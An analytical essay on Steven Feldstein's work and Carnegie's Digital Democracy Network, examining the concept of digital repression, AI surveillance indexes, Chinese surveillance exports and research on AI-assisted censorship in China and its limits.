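# Steven Feldstein and Carnegie's Digital Democracy Network on AI and democracy

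## The network, its editor and the idea of digital repression

The Digital Democracy Network is a group of researchers and activists who write about technology and politics, mostly in their own countries and regions. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, launched it in October 2021 with a volume of essays and an online event, *Digital Repression* (2021). Its members include academics such as Janjira Sombatpoonsiri of Chulalongkorn University in Thailand, campaigners such as 'Gbenga Sesan, who runs the digital-rights group Paradigm Initiative in Nigeria, and researchers from the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto. Nathan Law, a democracy activist and former Hong Kong legislator, has also written for it. According to Carnegie's project page, the network's purpose is to produce original analysis and share knowledge between regions. The Charles Stewart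 Mott Foundation paid for much of the launch, and the Ford Foundation, the Open Society Foundations and Britain's foreign ministry also contributed.

Steven Feldstein, who edits the network's collections, came to the subject from government. He was counsel to the US Senate's foreign relations committee from 2007 to 2011, then director of policy at USAID, the American foreign-aid agency. From 2014 to 2017 he was a deputy assistant secretary of state, responsible for democracy and human rights policy in Africa. His CV lists diplomatic missions to Ethiopia, which later became a case study in his book. He joined Carnegie in 2020 after three years at Boise State University. His Carnegie Endowment staff biography, *Steve Feldstein*, now lists him as director of the program that houses the network.

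The network has published four collections:

- Feldstein (2021), *Issues on the Frontlines of Technology and Politics*, October 2021: the digital after-effects of the COVID-19 pandemic, new methods of authoritarian control, disinformation, and case studies from India and Indonesia.
- Feldstein (2023), *New Digital Dilemmas*, November 2023: changing methods of repression, the power of technology platforms, geopolitics, and digital sovereignty, meaning a state's control over the data, networks and AI systems on which it depends.
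- Feldstein (2025), *Digital Democracy in a Divided Global Landscape*, May 2025: governments that pursue technological advantage at the expense of cooperation across borders.
- Feldstein and Joshi (2026), *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, September 2026: AI as an aid both to rulers and to the people who oppose them.

Carnegie began releasing the fourth collection's essays one at a time that spring, as Feldstein announced in a March letter to readers, *How Governments Use Tech to Erode Democracy* (2026). The letter and the collections carry a notice that Carnegie takes no institutional position on public policy and that the authors alone are responsible for their views. But the authors share an editor, so a network member's agreement with Feldstein is slightly weaker confirmation than an outsider's would be.

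### What counts as digital repression

Much of the network's vocabulary comes from Feldstein's book *The Rise of Digital Repression* (2021), published six months before the network's launch. In it, he set out to explain why governments use digital tools against their opponents, and why different governments choose different tools. He traces the book to 2017, when he had just left the State Department and began to hear about police methods in Xinjiang, in western China.

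Feldstein repeats the book's definition in an interview with the United States Institute of Peace, USIP's *Digital Technology's Evolving Role in Politics, Protest and Repression* (2021). Digital repression uses a particular means, information and communications technology. With it, someone acts to "surveil, coerce, or manipulate individuals or groups". And there is a purpose, which is to deter "specific activities or beliefs that challenge the state". Feldstein sorts the techniques into five types:

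- Surveillance. In Xinjiang the police collected DNA from the Uighur population, monitored calls and messages, and ran cameras with facial recognition in public squares, as Feldstein relates in the book's opening pages, which Princeton Alumni Weekly printed.
- Censorship. Nigeria's government banned Twitter in June 2021 after the company removed a post by President Muhammadu Buhari.
- Social manipulation and disinformation. Myanmar's military spread propaganda online to keep its own soldiers loyal and cut them off from outside opinion, a campaign that Sarah Gordon described in the network's first collection.
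- Internet shutdowns, which are deliberate cuts or slowdowns of access on a government's orders. Iran's authorities shut off nearly all access for almost a week in November 2019 while security forces killed hundreds of protesters, according to Mahsa Alimardani's essay in the second collection.
- Targeted persecution of online users. In Thailand, pro-government thugs with pipes attacked the activist Anurak Jeantawanicha over Facebook posts about planned protests. Feldstein tells the story on a page of the book that a blog reprinted, The Page 99 Test's *Steven Feldstein's "The Rise of Digital Repression"* (2021).

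Feldstein acknowledges that the types overlap. A government that floods social media with friendly posts is both spreading propaganda and censoring, because critical posts become hard to find. In E-International Relations' *Interview*, he argues for separating the types anyway because each needs its own set of tools. The last type fits poorly by that test, since beating someone over a Facebook post takes nothing more technical than reading the post. The definition also requires a digital means of repression, but in this case the digital element is the victim's offence.

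Espen Geelmuyden Rød, a political scientist at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, found the typology in *The Rise of Digital Repression* illuminating because it shows the possible routes to digital repression while governments keep adding to their methods. Carnegie's page for the book quotes Anita Gohdes (2022), who reviewed it for *Perspectives on Politics*, as calling it "the most detailed stocktaking" of the subject to date. Rød did not see why Feldstein gave AI and big data their own chapter near the end, with new concepts, since governments were already using both for repression. That objection has held up, because on Feldstein's own scheme AI is a way of doing surveillance, censorship or propaganda faster, and so belongs inside those types.

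In *Domestic Digital Repression and Cyber Peace*, Steinberg, Loyle and Carugati start from a 1978 definition of repression as the use or threat of physical violence against a person or organization inside the country, with the aim of imposing a cost and deterring whatever the government finds threatening. Feldstein keeps the aim of deterrence but doesn't require violence or an aim of imposing a cost. A definition based on violence would exclude filling someone's news feed with invented stories, and that person may never notice that anything has happened. His wording also isn't limited to targets inside the country, which leaves room for transnational repression, a state's action against its critics abroad.

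The purpose clause also separates digital repression from ordinary policing. A detective who pulls phone records to find a burglar is surveilling someone, but the burglar was not challenging the state.

The definition of digital repression is harder to apply when police in a democracy misuse a tool. In his piece for The Page 99 Test, Feldstein mentions American police forces that abuse facial recognition "for dubious purposes", and he treats them as evidence that digital repression threatens democracies too. But the definition requires an intent to deter dissent. If an officer runs a blurred image from a shop camera through face-matching software and arrests the wrong man, that is an abuse, possibly an unlawful one, but it is not digital repression, because the officer had no such intent. It is digital repression if the same department photographs a march and matches the faces so that people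 will think twice about joining the next one. The case is less clear if officers scan the march for burglary suspects and some of the marchers, knowing about the cameras, stay at home next time. The scan has deterred dissent, but the definition, read literally, excludes it because nobody intended that effect.

Feldstein tends to apply the term "digital repression" more loosely than he defines it. Feldstein (2023), in *Understanding the Incentives Driving Digital Repression*, cites India's police drones and facial recognition as a case of digital repression in a democracy, and quotes the network member Sangeeta Mahapatra's point that they arrived "without statutory basis or the consent of the surveilled". The lack of a law shows that nobody has put limits on the police, but it is little evidence of what they want. His other Indian evidence shows a purpose much more clearly. Prime Minister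 Narendra Modi's government pressed platforms to suppress criticism, and in 2021 it sent police to Twitter's offices after the company labelled a ruling-party post as manipulated.

The loose usage has some merit, because purposes are easy to hide and they change. Feldstein noted in the first collection that some governments used data from public health programs for unrelated police work during the pandemic. A face database built to catch thieves could also be put to other uses. But an observer who counts every unregulated camera as repression will find repression nearly everywhere, and will have trouble saying what is special about Xinjiang. It is probably better to treat unregulated surveillance as a capacity for repression, and to call it repression only when there is some sign of intent.

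### Why governments choose it

Feldstein calls rulers' desire to stay in office a principal explanation for digital repression. This motive alone explains very little, since leaders of democracies such as Sweden share it. It is mainly useful for countering a rival explanation, popular in Washington, that emphasizes the supply of technology and China's role as the supplier. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee, where Feldstein once worked, wrote in 2020 that China was working to export "its high-tech tools and authoritarian principles".

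Feldstein disagrees. He thinks conditions at home lead governments to look for tools, which they can then buy from many sellers. Spyware companies in Europe, Israel and the United States sell far more than Chinese ones do, and the Western firm Sandvine supplied censorship technology to Algeria and Uzbekistan. When he asked officials why they bought Chinese equipment, the most compelling reason they gave was that it was cheap. Akin Unver, another network member, similarly concluded in the first collection that economics matters more than ideology or geopolitics when a country decides where to buy its AI.

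The finding about price is good evidence against a Chinese grand strategy to remake other governments, but weaker evidence against supply as a cause. Feldstein also reports that Beijing subsidizes exports of advanced technology, and if a subsidy lets a poor government afford a city-wide camera system, then supply is part of the cause. He accepts that China has other kinds of influence, above all by example, since would-be autocrats can copy what it does. His claim is about the size of China's role, and he concludes from it that export controls will do little on their own, because general-purpose technology is almost impossible to hold back once companies have brought it to market.

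Feldstein then argues that digital tools suit a ruler who fears losing power. Protesters in the Arab uprisings of 2011 organized on social media. Governments in the region and beyond studied these protests and learned to use the same platforms to weaken protests and track the people behind them. But Feldstein describes a cat-and-mouse contest in which the advantage moves back and forth, and he warns against thinking that technology has overturned the balance between citizens and the state.

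Rulers who want to control the internet face what political scientists call a "dictator's digital dilemma": an open internet helps the opposition organize, while a closed one hurts business and angers the public. Jaclyn Kerr's *Political and Economic Tradeoffs* (2023) describes how researchers used models of this dilemma, along with type of regime, to explain the very different controls that states adopted. Feldstein takes up the idea in *How the Dictator's Digital Dilemma Constrains Leaders' Choices*, an excerpt from the book. How much the dilemma constrains a ruler surely depends on how much the ruler fears losing power. The Internet Society estimated that Iran's 2019 shutdown cost $33 million, which is not much to a government that thinks it may fall.

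Feldstein argues that rulers with the same motive choose different tools because their states differ in capacity and type of regime. In the USIP interview, he said digital tools can transform control in countries with strong security services ("think China or Russia") but do less in Bangladesh or Uganda, where the state lacks disciplined forces and people trained to interpret what the tools collect. Reyhan Topal, who reviewed the book for *The Information Society*, praised its attempt to measure digital repression and the capacity for it with an index of each.

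Two years later Russia looked like a weaker example. In the 2023 article Feldstein called China unique, and quoted two Russia specialists on the "vast gaps" between what the Kremlin wanted from facial recognition and what it could do. That leaves China as the main support for the claim that technology transforms repression. The other half of the claim, about weak states, has also become less secure. Feldstein and his co-author Shreya Joshi wrote in 2026 that the falling cost of running AI models is making these tools accessible to governments with less capacity.

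The pattern is clearer for regime type. Authoritarian governments use digital repression far more than liberal democracies do, and Feldstein calls the link causal because a government that already bans parties and censors speech will adopt digital versions of those methods. Democracies that use digital repression generally prefer disinformation to blocking websites or mass surveillance. His best example is Brazil, where the tradition of free expression is strong enough that outright censorship would cause a backlash, so politicians such as former president Jair Bolsonaro turned to disinformation instead. India is the exception that needs explaining, because it is a democracy but, by Feldstein's own account, led the world in internet shutdowns, which are among the most heavy-handed of these methods.

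### Thailand, the Philippines and Ethiopia

Feldstein did fieldwork for the book in Thailand. He was unsure whether anyone there would talk to him, so he planned a visit to the Philippines as a back-up. Senior Thai policymakers and intelligence officials did speak to him at length about why the state used digital tools against perceived threats, and he ended up using both countries in the book.

Feldstein found that the Thai government left most people alone, though it monitored influential users and blocked some websites, mostly over the monarchy, gambling or pornography. Officials and activists told him "we are not China". The government was much harsher towards the few people it regarded as a threat. In Cambodia, gunmen abducted a critic of the Thai military and monarchy. Three activists vanished on a trip to Vietnam, and someone attacked an exiled academic with a chemical spray at his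 home in Japan. State agents had previously relied on informal visits to people's homes, but from 2017 new laws gave the state wide powers to punish speech. Royalist groups helped by posting the profiles of people they accused of insulting the monarchy, and the government reportedly trained more than 100,000 students as "cyber scouts" to watch for offenders.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it seems. Feldstein presents the attacks abroad as part of the regime's hardening tactics, but he describes the gunmen in Cambodia as unidentified, and in his account none of the attacks involved a digital tool. The Thai case is stronger on two other points. Censorship there is older than the internet, which supports his view that political repression comes first and the technology follows. The government also held back from some measures when business leaders feared for foreign investment, which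 illustrates the dictator's digital dilemma.

In the Philippines, President Rodrigo Duterte relied on disinformation. His government spread propaganda and used social media to harass and intimidate critics. Chinese companies were installing a widely reported surveillance system in Manila at the time, but Feldstein judged it a side activity. The disinformation spread mainly through Facebook, an American company, and he asks whether Facebook or the Chinese companies did more to help Duterte. Even without an answer, the example weakens the China-centred account. Duterte's reliance on disinformation also fits what Feldstein wrote in the first collection, that elected leaders with illiberal aims want to shape opinion to stay in power and are wary of harsher methods.

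Ethiopia's government used shutdowns, alongside growing disinformation, surveillance and censorship. Feldstein's argument about capacity suggests why a shutdown might appeal to a weaker state: the government only has to give the telephone company an order, and it needs no analysts. But shutdowns are crude, and opposition groups switched to physical networks to pass on information about abuses. They eventually pressed the government into a change of leadership. Chinese companies had a considerable presence in Ethiopia, so the country was also a place to examine Beijing's role in repression. Feldstein concluded from all three of his cases that domestic politics mattered more. He found the Ethiopian opposition encouraging, and he advises other movements to adapt as it did and to seek pressure from abroad. Rød found the book's closing chapter on resistance refreshing and hopeful.

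The three governments shared a motive and differed in method, much as the theory predicts. Thailand had a practised censorship apparatus and an economy to protect, Duterte had elections to win, and Ethiopia's rulers faced unrest that they could not manage more subtly. But the countries differ in so many ways that the comparison cannot separate the effect of capacity from that of regime type. Rød also questioned the choice of cases, since all three were politically volatile, and wondered what digital repression does in stable autocracies and mature democracies. This is a gap in Feldstein's argument, because his boldest claim concerns strong, stable police states, but his fieldwork was in other kinds of states.

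## Counting AI surveillance and digital repression by country

Three case studies cannot show how common these methods are, so Feldstein also keeps two country-by-country records, which have almost no data in common. The AI Global Surveillance Index lists the governments that use AI surveillance, meaning monitoring that relies on AI to identify, track or assess people, and the companies that supply them. The digital repression score rates how heavily each country uses digital repression of every kind.

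### How Feldstein built the surveillance index

Feldstein (2019), in *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance*, covered 176 countries with one full-time researcher and some volunteers. They looked for three kinds of system:

- Smart city or safe city platforms, which connect cameras and sensors across a city to a command centre. These counted only if they had a direct link to public security.
- Facial recognition, which compares faces on camera with a database of images.
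- Smart policing, which feeds arrest records, locations, social media posts and other data into software that flags suspects or predicts crimes.

Feldstein left out supporting technology such as cloud computing, which has many other uses. He also left out automated passport gates, even though they match travellers' faces to their documents and check them against watch-lists.

The evidence came from public sources such as news reports, company documents and academic articles, in English and other languages. Feldstein ranked these sources by reliability. The *Financial Times* and similar outlets were in the top tier and major national media in the second, while blog posts and other web articles counted only if several other sources backed them up. He then marked each country yes or no for documented use of AI surveillance by the state. He excluded eight countries, including Hungary and Belarus,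 because the evidence was only circumstantial or anecdotal.

At least 75 countries were using AI for surveillance. Chinese companies supplied the technology to 63 of them, and Huawei alone supplied at least 50. The largest non-Chinese supplier was Japan's NEC, with 14 countries. American companies supplied 32 countries, led by IBM with 11.

Feldstein found AI surveillance in 51% of advanced democracies, compared with 37% of closed autocracies and 41% of the countries in between. He had expected to find it mostly in the Gulf or in "countries in China's orbit", according to Associated Press' *Researchers* (2019). He concluded that regime type poorly predicts which countries adopt the technology and that military spending is a better predictor, since 40 of the 50 biggest military spenders had it.

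Neither comparison is strong evidence. The biggest military spenders are mostly large or rich countries, which can afford more of everything, as Feldstein partly acknowledges. The index counts local as well as national use, so a single police department can put a country on the list, and a country with hundreds of departments is more likely to appear. Democracies also tend to have journalists who report on what the police buy, while a secretive autocracy with the same equipment might never enter the index.

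Feldstein's claim that the technology was spreading rapidly also rested on weak evidence. Freedom House's 2018 internet report found Chinese AI surveillance in 18 of 65 countries, and a year later he found it in 47 of the same 65. But different researchers made the two counts, using different methods. Some of Feldstein's sources dated from as early as 2012, and he admits that it is nearly impossible to say in which year a given system was running. Many of the 29 extra countries may already have had the equipment when Freedom House did its count.

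### The 2022 update

Feldstein returned to the subject in 2022 with a paper for the National Endowment for Democracy, an American foundation that supports democracy abroad. *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance* counts a fourth type of AI surveillance, social media monitoring, in which algorithms scan millions of online posts. The figures come from his *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)*, a dataset released the same year. He doesn't appear to have published a newer count.

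| | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries with AI surveillance | 75 of 176 | 97 of 179 |
| Smart city or safe city platforms | 56 | 64 |
| Facial recognition | 64 | 78 |
| Smart policing | 52 | 69 |
| Social media monitoring | not counted | 38 |

(The 2019 paper gives smart policing as 52 countries in its summary and 53 in the body.)

All three of the original types grew, so the new type cannot explain the whole increase. But the update also included "big data" systems, and three more years of searching will find old systems as well as new ones. Of the 97 countries, 52 were democracies. That figure isn't comparable with the 2019 percentages because Feldstein had switched to a classification by V-Dem, a research project that rates countries' political institutions. India and Singapore, which his 2019 table listed as democracies, were autocracies in the 2022 table.

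The index records only whether a government has a technology, not how much it has or how it uses it. In the 2019 table, China and Denmark both have ticks for all three kinds of system. Feldstein chose this design because he thought so little was known about actual use that grades for countries would mostly have reflected the researchers' biases. For the same reason, he didn't try to separate lawful surveillance from abuse.

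A tick may not even mean that a system works. A Thai technology expert told Feldstein about a minister who boasted of the smart city in Phuket, which turned out to be free Wi-Fi for tourists. The 2022 paper also reports that Lahore in Pakistan installed 8,000 cameras in 2016, but crime in the surrounding province stayed flat or rose over the next several years. In the Philippines, people told Feldstein that the government's Chinese surveillance equipment was largely "security theater".

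### IPVM's objections

The most detailed criticism came from IPVM, a trade publication on video surveillance. IPVM's *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper* begins by arguing that the index missed a great deal, since the Chinese camera maker Hikvision had made AI a standard part of its range and was selling it in virtually every country. Feldstein replied that he was interested in governments that use AI surveillance at scale. He wrote that he could learn little from a few cameras in a police department compared with a thousand linked to an operations centre. That is sensible to measure, but it doesn't quite match the paper, whose entry rule requires only documented presence and sets no minimum size.

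IPVM also found that some of the index's sources described ordinary cameras without AI, including 2009 case studies by the Swedish manufacturer Axis. One Canadian source was about leaking water pipes in Markham, and another was about facial recognition in shopping malls. Feldstein removed the mall and Axis material. He explained that the Markham article had never counted towards Canada's entry, and he changed its label to "smart city (non-surveillance)" to make that clear. Because the index had both missed real systems and included false ones, it is hard to know whether its count of 75 was too high or too low.

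IPVM also argued that the paper misjudged the contrast between China and Western democracies, because China uses AI surveillance far more. This is a fair criticism of the 51% and 37% figures, which count China as one closed autocracy with no more weight than Laos. Feldstein did write that autocracies are more prone to abuse the technology and that some, including China, use it for mass surveillance, but people repeat headline percentages more often than qualifications.

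The worst part of the index was its column of "key companies" in each country. For China it listed Axis, whose presence there was negligible, and omitted Megvii, a Chinese facial recognition firm that did 95% of its business in the country. SenseTime, then the world's most highly valued AI startup, appeared only under Mongolia. IPVM thought the ranking of suppliers mostly reflected which firms had publicized their projects, and that Huawei and IBM had simply documented theirs better. Feldstein accepted that the column was a problem but didn't want to drop company names entirely. The 2022 dataset describes them only as companies that the source material frequently mentions.

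This weakens the finding that Huawei leads the market "by a huge factor". The broader finding that Chinese firms are major suppliers still holds, because IPVM mainly complained that Feldstein had underestimated several of them.

### Does China spread authoritarian rule by selling cameras?

Feldstein already doubted in the 2019 paper that China was spreading its political system through these sales. He pointed out that Chinese companies sold as much to liberal democracies as to authoritarian states, and that repressive governments seldom relied on one supplier. Saudi Arabia, for example, had safe cities from Huawei, facial recognition cameras from NEC and mass surveillance systems from Britain's BAE. In the 2022 paper he added that countries such as Pakistan and Kenya have their own reasons to buy, because they face terrorism or insurgency.

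But he also reported that soft loans from China helped sell the equipment to countries like Laos and Uganda, which might not have obtained it otherwise. The *Wall Street Journal* found that Huawei technicians had also helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents.

The economists Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) examined the question with much more data in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*. They started from Feldstein's bibliography of 1,300 sources and confirmed 313 of them as international deals. The others weren't necessarily mistakes, because Feldstein had also collected material on domestic systems. They then searched company websites and news reports for more, and ended with 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021. China had 250 and the United States 215.

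Looking at the 100 largest economies, the economists found that China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to autocracies and weak democracies than to mature democracies, compared with its sales of other advanced technology such as robotics. The estimate is imprecise, and its standard error implies a range from roughly 2 to 42 points. American exports showed no such pattern. Chinese aid doesn't seem to explain the result, because the estimate hardly changed when the economists accounted for it.

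This finding is compatible with Feldstein's. Beraja and colleagues also found that China's deals split almost evenly between mature democracies and the rest. The tilt appears only when those deals are compared with China's other exports and with other exporters' deals. Their summary figures also support Feldstein's point about multiple suppliers. The average autocracy or weak democracy in the sample had 8.5 surveillance AI deals, of which 2.2 were with Chinese firms, so about three-quarters were with firms from elsewhere.

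Their finding on timing also supports Feldstein. Autocracies and weak democracies imported more Chinese surveillance AI in years of domestic unrest. Mature democracies did not, and unrest had no such effect on imports of other Chinese technology. This is roughly what one would expect if rulers buy surveillance tools because they fear unrest, which is Feldstein's account of local demand.

Beraja and colleagues conclude that China may be "exporting its surveillance state", because these imports coincided with a decline in the quality of elections and other institutions. But a ruler who faces protests may buy cameras and harass the opposition in the same year, and the harassment could have happened without the cameras. Showing that the exports contributed to the decline would require knowing what the buyers would have done if China had refused to sell. Most could have bought from other suppliers,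 though a poor government that depended on a Chinese loan may not have had that option.

The best evidence that the technology works comes from inside China, in *AI-tocracy* (2023), an earlier study by the same economists, Beraja, Kao and colleagues. They compared local police purchases of facial recognition with news reports of protests, demands and threats, and found that purchases rose in the quarter after unrest. Police buy most where they expect trouble, so changes in unrest after a purchase couldn't show whether the technology worked. The economists instead used the weather, which affects whether people protest and which the police don't control. Weather that usually brings unrest brought less of it where the police had already bought more facial recognition. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference.

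The design is clever but depends on press reports, and heavy surveillance might reduce the reporting of protests as well as the protests themselves. Beraja and colleagues argue that Chinese censors have generally not targeted news of local unrest. They also don't attribute China's political stability primarily to AI. The Peace Research Institute Oslo's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* is more sceptical. It accepts that surveillance may suppress some dissent but points out that people in China have kept protesting under the heaviest digital surveillance in the world.

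The same study helps explain China's strength as an exporter. Firms that won a police contract after local unrest became about three times as likely to start selling abroad. Chinese repression at home therefore seems to increase the supply of surveillance technology elsewhere, whether or not the government planned it. But the study measured the effect on unrest in a state with a great many cameras and trained police, and that effect may not carry over to the countries that buy the exports. In 2022 Feldstein quoted the political scientist Sheena Greitens, who had called rigorous evidence on the effects of Chinese surveillance platforms abroad "thin to nonexistent". The trade study has since improved the evidence on who buys the technology and when, but it doesn't measure the technology's effects in those countries.

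### The digital repression score

Feldstein's other measure does try to capture degree. It is based on the Digital Society Project's surveys of experts about the politics of the internet in each country. *Measuring online political activity* (Mechkova, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting dataset, which has 35 indicators and uses V-Dem's infrastructure. The project's *DSP Codebook v8* (2026) covers a more recent version.

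Feldstein (2026), in *Digital Repression Index (updated 2024 data)*, uses eight of these indicators: internet filtering, internet shutdowns, social media shutdowns, social media censorship, social media monitoring, arrests for political content, and false information spread domestically by the government and by political parties. He combines them using factor analysis, a statistical method that estimates one hidden quantity to explain why the eight tend to rise and fall together. Each country's score is its estimated amount of that quantity.

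Only the indicator for social media monitoring deals with surveillance, and none covers facial recognition or city cameras. A government could install cameras throughout its cities without changing its score, as long as it didn't use them to arrest people for what they post. The score is therefore a poor test of Feldstein and Joshi's claim that AI is a big factor in the recent rise. The indicator for political parties also fits poorly, since a party that spreads falsehoods may be in opposition and have no power to repress anyone.

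The scale has no natural unit. A higher score means more repression, and a negative score means relatively little. Feldstein's 2022 paper lists scores for 67 "swing states", his term for weak democracies and regimes that mix democracy with autocracy. The scores run from -1.25 for the Dominican Republic to 1.09 for Colombia, with Kenya at 0.00 and India at 0.97. It is strange that Colombia scores higher than Pakistan (0.65) and India, given India's record of internet shutdowns, so scores for single countries probably deserve some caution.

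In the network's 2026 collection, Feldstein and Joshi use the score to argue that repression is growing. The number of countries above the mean rose from 86 in 2021 to 91 in 2025, while the mean itself rose from 0.12 to 0.16. They report increases in states that were already repressive, such as China, Russia and Myanmar, and in some that historically scored low, such as the United States, Argentina and Italy.

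The first of these figures is almost worthless as evidence of a rise if it compares countries with each year's own mean, as the wording suggests. For example, if four countries score 0, 0, 1 and 3, the mean is 1 and only one country is above it. If the worst country then reforms and drops to 1.2 while the others stay the same, the mean falls to 0.55 and two countries are above it. The count has doubled, although no country became more repressive and one became much less so.

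The rise in the mean is better evidence, because it can happen only if the scores add up to more. But the rise is small. At 0.04, it is about 7% of the standard deviation among the 67 swing states, which is about 0.56 and measures how far scores typically lie from their average. If the score covers about 180 countries, about seven moving from Kenya's level to India's would produce the whole increase by themselves. The rise would probably look smaller still against the full range of countries, from North Korea to the most liberal democracies.

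The comparison is rough because the swing-state scores come from an older release, Feldstein's *Digital Repression Index (updated 2021 data)* (2022), which adjusted five indicators for how many people in a country use social media. A shift of 0.04 could also occur because the experts had become slightly more pessimistic, even if governments' behavior had not changed.

Other sources also suggest that digital repression is worsening. Scoop's *Rising And Resisting In The Darkness* (2026) reports that the campaign group Access Now and its partners counted at least 313 internet shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, the most they have ever recorded. TechRadar's *Global internet freedoms deteriorated (again) in 2025* (2025) reports that Freedom House found online rights had deteriorated in 27 of the 72 countries it assessed that year, and that the United States had one of the largest declines among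 the countries rated free. These sources aren't fully independent of the expert surveys, since the experts may well read both organizations' reports. But outsiders can verify a shutdown, so a record number of them is stronger evidence of worsening repression than a change of 0.04 in an average of expert opinion.

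## How AI helps rulers and protesters

In the introduction to *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, Feldstein and Joshi write that AI is "undoubtedly" a big factor in the recent rise in digital repression. They argue that it offers security services scale, speed and efficiency. Software agents can go through private messages, bank records, phone locations and drone footage much faster than human analysts can. Running advanced models is also getting cheaper, so states with little money or expertise can afford tools that only a few governments used before. Repression spreads as more leaders acquire these tools, a process Feldstein and Joshi call the "democratization" of repression.

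The steps about speed and cost are sound, although Feldstein and Joshi cite nothing for the fall in cost. It is less clear that cheaper models have led weaker states to adopt such tools, since they name no government that did so because the price fell. Running the model is also only part of the expense. Cheap AI might replace some of the trained analysts that Feldstein found lacking in Bangladesh and Uganda, but an agent that reads bank records still needs a bank to hand them over, and the government still needs police to act on what it finds.

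Their starting claim, that a small number of repressive states were the main users of AI in 2021, also conflicts with Feldstein's own data. His surveillance index already listed 75 countries using AI surveillance in 2019, many of them democracies. Perhaps they meant only repressive uses, or only newer tools such as language models, but the index doesn't separate those from the rest.

The claim that AI caused much of the rise in digital repression is unproven. AI spread between 2021 and 2025 while the repression score went up slightly. But in the same years Myanmar's army seized power and Russia invaded Ukraine, and both governments had reasons to tighten control of the internet with or without AI. A fair test would compare the change in repression in countries that adopted AI with the change in countries that didn't. Feldstein can't run that test with his own figures, because his count of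 adopters stops in 2022.

### Censorship in China

In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, an essay in the collection, the Hong Kong activist Nathan Law (2026) uses a blocked WeChat message to illustrate how far AI censorship reaches into private life. In September 2025, a live microphone caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. Chinese platforms soon suppressed discussion of the exchange, and a WeChat user found that a private joke about immortality never reached a colleague. But a simple list of banned words could have blocked the message, since another user tried the same phrase and got the same result. According to ChinaFile's *Service-Level Censorship*, Chinese platforms generally automate their censorship with keyword lists.

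AI matters more for handling the volume of posts and for catching those that contain no banned word. China had 1.05 billion internet users by 2023, far too many for human reviewers alone. According to Law, AI first scans text, photos and video and removes or flags what looks sensitive, then people decide the ambiguous cases. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, found the same division of labour. Baidu sells a system that sorts posts into high-risk and standard queues and leaves satire and coded speech to people. In 2025, Chinese companies were still advertising for reviewers with "political acumen".

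Law thinks censorship will still need people because of what scholars call the authoritarian data problem. A censorship model learns from examples of forbidden posts. People who fear punishment don't write such posts, or they disguise them with puns and homophones, so the model gets fewer useful examples as repression increases. The model is therefore least reliable in a crisis, when people start to say what they had kept to themselves.

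The political scientist Eddie Yang tested the idea with 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, and a model that a Chinese company used to score political sensitivity. Yang reports in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that the model became less accurate as repression increased, especially during political crises. Farrell (2023) explains in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* that adding more of the same censored data barely helped, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter improved the model significantly.

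Law is more doubtful about foreign data. Political talk on Western platforms differs from the coded speech on Weibo, and Law cites simulations in which foreign data did not make up for the bias in domestic data. The findings are compatible, because foreign posts can help a good deal without removing all the bias. But Law plays down the help, while Yang and Roberts (2023), in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, want scholars and governments to pay more attention to it.

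It also complicates Law's advice to dissidents. He suggests that Chinese users of Western platforms write as plainly as possible, so that censors can't collect new code words from them. But domestic platforms lack plain criticism in Chinese, and such criticism is presumably what made the Twitter posts so useful to the censorship model. Following his advice might therefore give censors more material for improving the model.

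The data problem is also worst for a model that has to learn censorship from labelled posts. A large language model has already trained on a huge amount of text, much of it uncensored, and it can follow written instructions about what to look for. In *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, Wan, Li and Huang (2026) tested five models on 7,744 Chinese-language Google Maps reviews, 900 of which contained coded language. (The Chinese for "newspaper eat" sounds like a hurried "not tasty".) Gemini-2.5-Flash found 92% of the coded reviews, but a third of the reviews it flagged contained no code. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 found 79%, with fewer false alarms.

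Wan and colleagues stress the failures, but a censor with human reviewers to check the results might be happy with 92%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the best ones now are much stronger. But restaurant reviews are an easier target than political speech, where people have more to lose and change their code more often.

In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) found that models got better at spotting coded language when the prompt included a classification of the ways people disguise words. The same classification also helped on 800 Chinese reviews without any adaptation. A written description of these methods can therefore partly make up for the missing examples.

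So Law goes too far in writing that "AI cannot censor ideas it has never read". A model may well recognize a new pun from its sound, and human reviewers read much of what the model misses. Ryan and colleagues found that employers expect these reviewers to report the system's mistakes, including new slang, so that engineers can improve it. A slogan that gets through could be in the training data within days. Law's best example is the blank paper that protesters held up in 2022 against COVID-19 restrictions, which had no text to detect, but even that advantage lasts only until the censors notice.

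In *AI-tocracy: How Automated Censorship Works in China* (2025), Cao, Li and Yue examined a censorship system that a leading Chinese internet company sells. (Beraja and colleagues' study has the same main title.) They found a notable gap between the system's decisions and those of human-led censorship, which supports Law. But they concluded that its main strength was profiling users and sorting information on a large scale. A government can benefit from that even if the software misjudges many posts, since someone whose pun gets past the filter may still end up on a list.

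### The problem of false alarms

In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) raise an objection that would apply even with good data. Any system that labels people as risky needs a threshold. With a low threshold, the police harass many innocent people, who may turn against the government, but raising it means missing real opponents. And because opponents are rare, most alarms will be false. Suppose the police scan a million people, of whom ten are real threats, with software that is right 99% of the time. The software will probably flag all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people.

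The coded restaurant reviews show the same difficulty. They made up about 12% of the test set, but Wan and colleagues found only 19 in an ordinary sample of 5,391 reviews. If Gemini's error rates stayed the same in such a sample, it would raise about 18 false alarms for every coded review it caught.

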